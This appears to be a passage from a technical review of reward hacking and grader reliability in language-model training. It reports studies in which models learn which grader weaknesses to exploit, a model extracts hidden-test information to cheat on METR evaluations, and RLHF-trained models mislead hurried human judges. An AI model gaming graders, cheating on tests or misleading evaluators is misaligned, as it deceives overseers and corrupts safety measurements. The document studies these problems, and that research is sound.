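Helff and colleagues also tested public models on 1,000 of these tasks. They report that models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers take the shortcut and that other models don't. None of the other models ever took it, but the models trained with checkers varied. GPT-5 nano took the shortcut in 368 tasks, GPT-5 took it in 4, and two Olmo 3 models never did. The researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. A cleaner comparison is between Olmo 3 32B, which never took the shortcut, and Olmo 3.1 32B, which had longer reinforcement learning in the same setup and took it in 13 tasks.

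### Learning what the grader accepts

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs that a policy learns to distinguish what the grader accepts from what the task requires. A policy could also stumble on an exploit and repeat it only because it is rewarded. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO on competition programming problems. The proxy score was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three known weaknesses, and the truth score came from a complete suite.

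The proxy score climbed to 0.86, while the truth score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. A response counted as a hack if it passed at least 80 percent of the training suite but scored below 10 percent on the complete suite. Hacks didn't consistently make up a quarter of responses until about step 164. Before then, the policy increasingly wrote genuine attempts that passed the training tests but only part of the complete suite. An evaluator who watched only for outright hacks would have missed about 60 steps of decline.

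At each checkpoint the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the training grader would accept it, and what explained any difference. Two other language models marked the replies. Good answers to the first question became common near step 27, to the second near step 47, and to the third near step 103, all before the model began hacking frequently. When describing hacked solutions, the model treated 82 percent as correct at step 40. By step 200 it treated only 14 percent as correct and acknowledged that 74 percent were wrong.

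The forecasts are more convincing than the exact lead times, which depend on the thresholds because reply quality and hack rate are different quantities. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 percent of responses were hacks, those with the best replies reached a hack rate of 37 percent within 20 steps, and those with the worst reached 5 percent. The replies therefore contained information about later hacking that the current hack rate did not.

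The researchers then copied the model at about step 180, when 40 percent of its responses were hacks, and continued training the copies with different graders. When they repaired two of the three weaknesses, hacking concentrated on the remaining one, at rates between 49 and 61 percent. When they trained on the truth score, hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, while the model's replies about exploits stayed nearly as good. After 80 such steps they restored the flawed grader, and hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

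Beigi and colleagues take the quick return as a sign that the knowledge survives when the behaviour stops. A simpler explanation is that if 3 percent of responses are still hacks, about four in ten groups of 16 will contain at least one, so GRPO can start rewarding hacks again immediately. Either way, repairing a grader late in training may leave a model that quickly exploits the next faulty one. The researchers chose the three weaknesses themselves, and they caution that the ability may take a different form outside programming. But they think some of it carries over, because checkpoints with better replies also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. This is a correlation across checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training.

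### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The difference between passing the tests and doing the task also matters when measuring finished models. In June, METR (2026) used its own suite of software tasks to try to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent setup. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score higher by exploiting a fault in the evaluation or using a method the task forbids. In some runs, Sol extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

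In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, passes five by cheating and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent (three out of five) if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, so these tasks lie beyond the horizon if cheating counts as failure and within it under the other two rules.

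| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

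METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that a model that cheated couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. It also depends on detecting the cheating, and every missed case raises the estimate. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. It may also bias the result upwards if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can pass by any means, and the result lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

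METR believes that the amount of cheating also depends on the wording of the tasks and the instructions in the agent setup, so a different prompt could have changed all three figures. METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

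## How far the truth score itself can be trusted

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same runs and differed only in how they counted cheating. Every truth score depends on choices like this because it is an imperfect measurement of the objective. *Reliability* is the extent to which graders give the same verdict on the same answer. *Validity* is the extent to which their verdicts match what the developers want. Two graders who both overrate long answers can agree almost perfectly, and both will overrate the answers of a policy that learns to write long ones.

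### Counting agreement

Suppose an expert and a language model grade the same 100 criteria. The expert finds 60 met and 40 unmet. The model marks 54 of those 60 as met, and 12 of the other 40.

Their *criterion-level agreement* is the share of matching verdicts, here (54 + 28)/100, or 82 percent. The model marks 12 unmet criteria as met and 6 met criteria as unmet. Mahmoud and colleagues report these errors as shares of all verdicts, 12 and 6 percent. More commonly, the false positive rate is the share of unmet criteria marked as met, here 12/40, or 30 percent, and the false negative rate is the share of met criteria marked as unmet, here 6/60, or 10 percent. The same grader could therefore have a reported false positive rate of 12 percent in one paper and 30 percent in another.

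Agreement can also make a useless grader look good. If the expert had found 90 of the 100 criteria met, a grader that credited everything would agree with 90 percent of the verdicts. *Macro-F1* guards against this by scoring each verdict separately and averaging the two scores. The score for a verdict is twice the number of times both graders gave it, divided by the total number of times either of them gave it, counting each grader separately:

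$$F_1^{\text{met}}=\frac{2\times54}{60+66}\approx0.86,\qquad F_1^{\text{unmet}}=\frac{2\times28}{40+34}\approx0.76$$

The macro-F1 is about 0.81, which papers often write as 81. The grader that credits everything has an F1 of 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "unmet", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

### Graders compared with experts

HealthBench includes physicians' verdicts for testing graders, with about two physicians judging each of 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports balanced F1 scores, which serve the same purpose as macro-F1, of 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the grader used for that paper's main results, scores 0.62.

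Random mistakes by physicians are enough to explain why a model can agree with them more often than they agree with each other. If each physician independently gives the wrong verdict 20 percent of the time, two physicians agree on 68 percent of verdicts, while a perfect grader agrees with each of them on 80 percent. However, a grader that had learned the physicians' shared mistakes could also agree with them more often than the average physician does, so the 0.71 doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 is right more often.

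DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst on criteria about complex responses, scoring 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. The paper argues that such errors don't affect its comparison between training methods, because the same grader marked every method's answers. That is true only if the errors affect all the methods' answers equally. The researchers also tried a second grader, from the same family as the training grader. Of the physicians' criteria on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed the untrained model, the second grader passed 27.5 percent. For the models trained on the additive reward, it passed 44 to 46 percent. At least one of the two graders must therefore make different errors on the trained models' answers than on the untrained model's.

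Mahmoud and colleagues first compared candidate training graders with the majority vote of their panel. The two error columns are shares of all verdicts.

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly refused, medicine | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 90.4% |
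| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 2.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% |

In medicine, GPT-5-mini agrees with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B does, but it gives half as much false credit again.

They then compared the panel and both training graders with human experts.

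| Grader | Macro-F1, medicine | Macro-F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agreed with the experts only slightly more than the strong training grader did. Its main advantage as a check is that the policy never trained on its verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these scores are in the range of agreement between human experts on similar benchmarks, so even a perfect grader might not have scored much higher.

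The experts marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, using different rubrics from those in the training runs. The comparison therefore shows that the panel is competent on ordinary answers, but doesn't test it on the long answers written by a policy trained against a rubric, where a truth score matters most.

### How a panel votes

If three graders each err independently on 10 percent of criteria, the panel's error rate depends on how many of them must credit a criterion for the panel to credit it.

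| Votes needed for credit | Unmet criteria credited | Met criteria refused |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| One | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The exploitation rate counts a new credit as false only if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the training grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. All three members reject four of them, and exactly two members reject another two. The exploitation rate is 40 percent, but a majority rule would make it 60 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds. That is correct with respect to split votes, but it assumes that every unanimous rejection is right.

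Voting helps only if the graders make different mistakes, and these three models probably made many of the same ones. Each grader agreed with the other two on 95 to 97 percent of verdicts. If each differed from the experts on a fifth of verdicts, independently of the others, any two graders would agree on only 68 percent. The comparison is rough because the answers and measures differ, but it suggests that the graders mostly disagreed with the experts on the same answers. That would also explain why the unanimous verdict scored within about a point of each grader. Either the three graders make the same mistakes or the experts made mistakes that all three avoided, and only more expert verdicts on the same answers could settle which.

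The choice of rule also affects which prompts count. In the comparison of the trained and untrained medical models, a majority rule gave a winner both with and without the rubric on 432 of 500 prompts. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 70.4 percent of those prompts. Requiring unanimity raised that share to 76.5 percent but left only 255 prompts, presumably those with the clearest differences.

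### Mistakes that graders share

Graders from different companies can make the same mistakes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do similar jobs and share many faults. He had language models judge whether the source article supported each of 7,793 summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for pairs of human raters. Yet every language model he tested matched the human labels only 70 to 74 percent of the time.

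These figures show how often the two models missed together. When two graders disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the human label. If their error rates are $w_1$ and $w_2$ and they disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, then

$$\text{both wrong}=\frac{w_1+w_2-d}{2}$$

The two models had error rates of 26 to 30 percent and disagreed with each other on 11 percent of the summaries, so they both contradicted the human label on more than a fifth of them. Some of these labels were probably wrong, since the human raters often disagreed with each other, but an evaluator who took the models' 89 percent agreement as a sign of accuracy would be badly misled.

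Graders can also make the same mistakes because they share instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the training graders and the panel the same grading prompt. It allows credit for a response that gives only one of the examples a criterion lists after "such as". If that is too lenient for some medical criterion, every grader can give the same undeserved credit, and comparing their scores won't reveal it.

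### Strong graders that contradict each other

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports comparisons of trained and untrained models by two strong graders that did not see a rubric. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2 percent of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3 percent. These percentages exclude ties and pairs where the grader's preference changed when the answer order was reversed. The full counts, out of 300 pairs per comparison, are less extreme but still contradictory.

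| Comparison with the untrained model | Grader | Prefers untrained | Undecided | Prefers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive reward, science | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 |
| Additive reward, science | GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 |
| ProRubric, medicine | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64 | 104 | 132 |
| ProRubric, medicine | GPT-5.6-luna | 162 | 98 | 40 |

The two graders therefore also disagree about whether ProRubric, the paper's own method, left the medical model better or worse than no training.

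In science, the disagreement seems to be about what makes a good answer. Training made the answers more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also marked them as less focused when it graded separate criteria. Among the trained model's answers that it preferred overall, at most 1 percent passed the criterion against repetition and unnecessary material, compared with 35 to 42 percent for the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, while GPT-5.6-luna didn't. A more accurate grader couldn't resolve this disagreement, because the developers have to decide how much completeness should count.

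Large differences between models tend to hold up better than the scores when the grader changes. On appropriateness in medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the untrained model 54.1 and the additively trained one 26.0, while GPT-5.6-luna gave them 33.7 and 14.4. The rank correlation between the two graders over eleven models was 0.84. But a lead of two or three points may depend entirely on the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored ProRubric higher than simply grouping the original criteria (36.8 to 34.9), while GPT-5.6-luna scored it lower (20.3 to 22.4).

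*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern when measuring sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's false belief. On the same responses, DeepSeek labelled 6.67 percent sycophantic and GPT-4o-mini labelled 35.30 percent, although the curves across experimental conditions had much the same shape under each grader. The graders seemed to differ on hedged answers that neither endorse nor refute the false belief. GPT-4o-mini also marked 11.6 percent of the answers about objective facts as both correct and endorsing the misconception, a contradiction that never appeared in DeepSeek's labels.

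### People who accept wrong answers

A policy can also learn to persuade people, so using human graders doesn't remove the problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on rewards meant to imitate human judgment. People then judged answers the models gave before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program.

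| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Human error rate before | Human error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Accuracy hardly improved. On story questions that both versions of the model got wrong, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with the task-specific reward. These graders had an error rate of 58.5 percent on questions with two choices, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

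The programming task also shows the difference between reliability and validity. Two people's verdicts on a program had a correlation of 0.63. If their mistakes were independent given whether the program was correct, each person's correlation with correctness would be $\sqrt{0.63}\approx0.79$. It was 0.49, so people must have made many of the same mistakes. They typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. Passing the two simplest tests, which was the training reward, predicted their verdicts better (0.59) than correctness did. A truth score built from these verdicts would have correlated more strongly with the proxy than with the objective.

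But the story experiment has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the policy received only the beginning of each story. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, that wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training and the reward hacking disappeared.

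The missing text is probably only part of the explanation. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the proxy score rose. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the prompts were cut short, but they didn't retrain the model. The original experiment still shows that hurried people can be misled, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead them.

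In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, more than 80 percent of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating after training on human feedback. In a marketplace test, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements all became more common. These results support the general concern, but the study doesn't repeat Wen and colleagues' test of whether people accept more wrong answers.

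### Using the same truth score again and again

The truth score can still be inflated when it is kept out of the reward, because developers also use it to choose between checkpoints and training methods. This favors models whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each truth score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will, on average, be 1.9 points too high. Checkpoints from one run usually answer the same test prompts, so they share some of their errors and the overestimate is smaller.

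Scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes the error caused by the choice of prompts, but not the grader's biases. If the grader overrates long answers, it will score checkpoints that write them too highly on new prompts as well as old ones. Detecting this bias requires a different kind of grader.

In the medical run with the weak training grader, the policy's panel score was 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350. Choosing the later checkpoint on that basis would be little better than choosing at random. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the earlier checkpoint scored higher, at 0.291 against 0.285.

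The same thing happens across a research field when everyone tries methods on one benchmark and publishes the winners. Gehrmann warns that relying on a few leaderboards encourages developers to fit the peculiarities of those leaderboards. He recommends that researchers on reward models and metrics share methods, but not use a reward model as a metric or a metric as a reward model. Fixing the evaluation in advance also helps. For their comparison across subjects, the ProRubric researchers settled the prompts and criteria before training finished, so they couldn't choose the criteria that made their method look best.

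### When a proxy is the better measure

A narrow, well-specified proxy can be more consistent than an expert's overall grade, and sometimes more accurate. Experts get tired, interpret vague criteria differently and disagree about quality. METR's maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. A program that applies an exact rule has none of these problems, although the rule may be wrong.

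Gehrmann found that small specialised graders can sometimes beat large general ones. On the summaries, a model trained for the task correlated at 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with at most 0.50 for the language models. Part of that lead may come from the trained model having learned these raters' habits. He also tested CometKiwi, a translation metric with 550 million parameters, on choosing the better of two translations.

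| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

The metric was three years old and far smaller than the other models, but it did best on translation into Chinese. It did much worse than GPT-4o on both kinds of translation into English, so a specialised metric does not always do better than a general model.

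Broad criteria can also be hard to apply even when they describe the objective well. The ProRubric researchers tested the extra criterion added to their rubrics, which asks whether an answer suits the question and the person asking. The training grader marked it unmet for 54.0 percent of the untrained model's answers. Deleting the most important sentence from each answer raised this only to 57.1 percent, barely more than the 56.3 percent for paraphrases that kept the content. Stuffing the answers with terms from the rubric raised it to 81.7 percent. With this criterion, the grader detected padding but mostly missed the removal of the main advice, which a specific criterion could have checked directly.

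How useful a proxy's consistency is depends on whether the policy has learned to exploit the proxy. Suppose one checkpoint is 3 points better than another. If experts grade 25 answers from each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points per answer, they will rank the checkpoints correctly about 86 percent of the time. A proxy that has no random error but overrates the worse checkpoint by 1 point will always rank them correctly. If the worse checkpoint instead gains 5 undeserved points by exploiting the proxy, the proxy will always score it higher, however many answers we use. With 400 answers from each checkpoint, the experts will almost always choose the better one, provided that the policy hasn't learned to mislead them too.

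## Choosing which score to act on

A training run needs about a million graded responses, while a decision about stopping or release may need only a few hundred. An evaluator can therefore use a different score for each purpose. A score's usefulness depends on five things: how accurately it ranks the current policy's responses, whether training has used it, how much of the objective it covers, how noisy it is and what it costs.

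| Decision | Score to act on | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model | Proxy score | Ranking accuracy and cost |
| Stopping training | Truth score on a fixed set of prompts | Independence from training |
| Comparing two methods | Truth score on the same prompts for both | Independence and low noise |
| Approving a release | Several truth scores, including human review | Coverage of the objective |
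| Finding the cause of a fault | Both scores, criterion by criterion | Detail |

### Updating the model

Graded truth usually takes too many resources to use for the training updates themselves, so developers use the proxy. The proxy must rank responses well, and developers can check this before training with a selection-error audit that includes the exploits they suspect.

Developers can trust some proxies without much further checking. If an exact program tests everything they want, the proxy and the truth score are the same. A weak proxy can also be good enough for a short run. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak and strong training graders produced equally good models after 50 steps. But developers can't count on the early steps being safe, because appropriateness fell sharply within the first 50 steps of the ProRubric experiments.

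Sometimes a better score takes little more work to obtain than the faulty one. In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model that numbered its tokens differently. A faulty connection passed the policy's token numbers to the reward model without converting them, so the reward model scored different text from what a user would read. Ordinary training raised this faulty score from −1.9 to 9.6, and the answers reached the 2,048-token limit by step 235.

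The repair converted the answer to text before scoring it. A run that trained on the repaired score alone ended at 6.12 on that score. The paper's method also trained on the repaired score but gave less weight to responses that the faulty connection overrated, and it ended at 4.90 with much longer answers. Each method was run only once, and the two runs averaged their losses differently, so they don't show that the weighting did harm, but they do suggest fixing the grader before trying anything more elaborate.

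### Stopping training

The proxy score is a poor guide to when to stop training, because training keeps raising it. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. Deciding when to stop requires a truth score that training hasn't used, measured on the same prompts each time.

Using the stronger grader on 300 responses at each of 19 checkpoints is affordable, because that is only 5,700 responses, compared with about a million graded in training. Even if the stronger grader costs 20 times as much per response, it adds only about 11 percent to the cost of grading.

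Noise is the larger problem. Suppose the truth score of a typical answer moves up or down by 20 points between two checkpoints. The average change over 300 prompts then has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a one-point fall could easily be chance. In some of their runs, Ye and Benton collected about 100 expert grades every 50 steps and stopped if the score had fallen by at least one standard deviation.

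A developer who saves every checkpoint can wait for a second bad result, since waiting only wastes some computing. The developer should then go back to an earlier checkpoint, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. Copying the stopping point from an earlier run is risky because, in their experiments, runs with identical data but different random seeds passed the peak at different times.

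### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to track the truth score without using a stronger grader. The panel scores a model's answers much higher when the model has the rubric in its instructions than when it sees only the question. The *self-internalisation gap* measures how close the ordinary policy has come to writing those better answers without the rubric.

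At each checkpoint, the policy writes $K=10$ responses to each of $N=300$ test prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then compute the average log-probability per token that the same policy gives each response $o_{ij}$, once with the rubric in its instructions ($\ell^{\text{rubric}}$) and once with the prompt alone ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$). The gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij})-\ell^{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

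If the tokens' log-probabilities average −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3, so removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26 percent less likely. When the gap is near zero, the policy is about as likely to write the same answer without the rubric as with it. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the two versions of the policy.

In each main run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 across checkpoints, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak graders, the gap stopped closing midway through training. For three sizes of policy trained against the weak medical grader, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 for stopping at the proxy's peak.

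The gap could also close if the policy got worse at using the rubric, so the panel graded the answers written with the rubric in view. With the weak grader, those answers' scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in the medical run and between 0.65 and 0.69 in the science run. Growing length doesn't explain the result either, because answers grew most under the weak graders, where the gap stopped closing.

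The main weakness of the gap is that it depends on the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing to the end, yet graders without the rubric preferred the starting model. The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise steeply and then flatten will correlate strongly within one run. The agreement about when to stop is better evidence, but the stopping point made little difference, since even choosing it by the proxy lost less than two points. All the policies came from the Qwen2.5 family, with one run per setting.

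### Improving the proxy and carrying on

Developers can also use expert grades to improve the proxy, then resume training. Ye and Benton tested this on short stories written by Qwen3-8B and on plans for AI alignment experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5, again with stronger Claude models in place of the human experts. In both cases the policy and the proxy grader started as copies of the same model.

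They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 grades and raised the expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain other methods recovered and how many times fewer expert grades they needed.

| Proxy grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unimproved, stopped at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| New rubrics in its instructions | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
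| Fine-tuned on fewer expert assessments | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more expert assessments | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

A strong language model wrote each new rubric after reading ten responses and the expert's and the proxy's assessments of them. The researchers generated several rubrics this way and combined the three whose scores correlated best with the expert's. They used most of the expert grades to choose among rubrics and watch for over-optimisation. For research plans, the original proxy did slightly better than the revised one.

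Fine-tuning changes the grader's parameters so that it learns to write assessments like the expert's. The expert's comments mattered more than the numerical marks. A proxy trained only to predict the marks, on as many examples as the largest fine-tuning run used, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. Training a proxy on the comments alone worked as well as training it on both.

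Over-optimisation returns because each update fits the proxy to the responses the policy writes at that point. Over the next few hundred steps, the policy shifts to other responses, and the proxy's agreement with the expert falls again. With new rubrics, agreement after an update usually didn't recover to its level at the start of training. The later proxies also gave nearly full marks to everything, which left little for the policy to learn from. Gao and colleagues calculated the gains from replacing the grader in stages by assuming that each new grader works as well as the first, but the updated rubrics did not. Fine-tuned proxies lasted much longer, although some of the cheaper runs on stories became unstable in later rounds.

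The expert's score also stops being an independent check once a proxy has been trained on it. Ye and Benton judged success by the same expert they had used to train the proxy. Even training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the policy collapse into repetitive output, and they had to choose the cutoff by hand. A developer who uses this method would therefore need another grader to evaluate the result. The study had only one or two runs per method, and human experts may be less consistent than a language model.

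### Comparing two training methods

To compare two training methods, an evaluator should grade both models' answers to the same prompts with a grader that neither method used. Tian and colleagues did this after training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, once with ordinary GRPO and once with STAR-GRPO. Both runs used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader.

In STAR-GRPO, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gives each response an overall score without seeing the rubric. If $D$ is the proxy score minus this second score, the response gets the weight

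$$w=\exp\left(-2\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{D}{0.1}-1.645\right)\right)$$

A response with a proxy score of 0.8 keeps its full weight if the second model gives it 0.7. Its weight drops to 0.49 if the second model gives it 0.6, and to 0.07 if the second model gives it 0.5. A low weight reduces the response's effect on its own update and on the group's average. The policy still trains on the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, evaluates the result.

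| Score on HealthBench-Hard | Ordinary GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.5640 | 0.5492 |
| Independent grader (Claude) | 0.2706 | 0.3174 |
| Difference | 0.2935 | 0.2318 |
| Overclaims | 24.6% | 22.0% |

These are two separate runs at the same checkpoint, so the lower proxy score doesn't mean that the score fell during training. An evaluator who went by the proxy would have kept the ordinary run, which leads by 1.5 points, even though STAR-GRPO leads by 4.7 points on the independent grader's score. STAR-GRPO's proxy score is still far above its independent one, so the method reduced the overrating but didn't remove it.

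The 4.7-point lead is uncertain because each method had one run and the policy gave one answer per prompt. Yang and colleagues' dropout experiments included a setup with the same model, test, training grader and evaluating grader, and two of their runs with identical settings differed by 3.1 points, so chance could account for much of the lead.

The choice of checkpoint can also change the result of a comparison between methods. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's responses differ. Its best checkpoint had a truth score of 31.0 percent, practically equal to ordinary training's 31.2, but over steps 400 to 600 it averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. A developer who stops at the peak has little reason to prefer either method, but one who always trains for 600 steps should avoid POW3R. Developers should compare methods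 under the stopping rule they use.

### Correcting many cheap grades with a few expensive ones

A cheap grader can score 10,000 responses but may be badly biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine the cheap grader's scores with a small set of accurate ones. The resulting confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the cheap grader is.

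In an invented example, the cheap grader's mean on 10,000 responses is 0.72. The evaluator draws 300 of them at random and has an expensive grader score them too. On these 300, the cheap mean is 0.71 and the expensive mean is 0.31, so the cheap grader is 0.40 too high. The corrected estimate is

$$0.72+(0.31-0.71)=0.32$$

If the differences between the two graders' scores have a standard deviation of 0.45, the correction has a standard error of $0.45/\sqrt{300}\approx0.026$. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.37, which rules out anything near 0.72.

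The expensive grades do nearly all the work here, since on their own they would have given 0.31. The cheap grades add only that the 300 responses happened to score 0.01 below the average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula, with a factor $\lambda$ for how much the cheap grades count:

$$\hat\theta=\lambda\,\bar g_{\text{large}}+\left(\bar Z_{\text{sample}}-\lambda\,\bar g_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

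Here $\bar g$ is a mean cheap grade and $\bar Z$ is a mean expensive one. Any fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased estimate. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the cheap grades, and $\lambda=1$ gives the calculation above. *PPI++* (2023) chooses $\lambda$ from the data.

Suppose each grader's scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.40, which implies a correlation of about 0.37 between the two graders' scores. Using only the expensive grades gives a standard error of 0.023, and the full correction with $\lambda=1$ gives a slightly larger one. The best $\lambda$ lowers the standard error to 0.021, which is equivalent to adding 47 expensive grades. With a correlation of 0.8, the cheap grades would be worth more than 500 additional expensive ones. The ten thousand cheap grades therefore help much only if the cheap grader mostly agrees with the expensive one about which responses are better.

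A constant correction also ignores the possibility that the cheap grader overrates bad answers more than good ones. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, replace it with a curve $f$ that converts each cheap score $S$ into the expensive score $Y$ one would expect. With $n$ responses, of which a subset $L$ has expensive grades, their estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(S_i)+\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}\left(Y_i-f^{(-i)}(S_i)\right)$$

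The second sum corrects whatever average error the curve leaves. The curve $f^{(-i)}$ is fitted without the part of the data that contains response $i$, because a curve looks more accurate than it is on the data it was fitted to. The curve can also account for the length of the response, which helps with graders that favour long answers.

They tested this on five models and 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 as the expensive grader, which cost 16 times as much as the cheap one. With expensive grades for 5 percent of the data, the method ranked 99 percent of model pairs correctly. Confidence intervals from the raw cheap scores never contained the right value in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time.

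The paper reports a 14-fold saving, which matches a calculation where only one model's responses get expensive grades. If a cheap grade costs 1 unit and an expensive one costs 16, expensive grades for all five models cost $5\times16=80$ units per prompt. Cheap grades for all five, plus expensive grades for 5 percent of one model's responses, cost $5+0.8=5.8$ units. If 5 percent of every model's responses need expensive grades, the saving falls to about 9-fold.

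### Why each checkpoint needs a new correction

A correction fitted to one model's responses may be too small for another's, even on the same prompts, because the cheap grader may overrate the second model's responses more. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, the curve fitted to one model also worked for three others, but it overrated a deliberately unhelpful model by 0.31.

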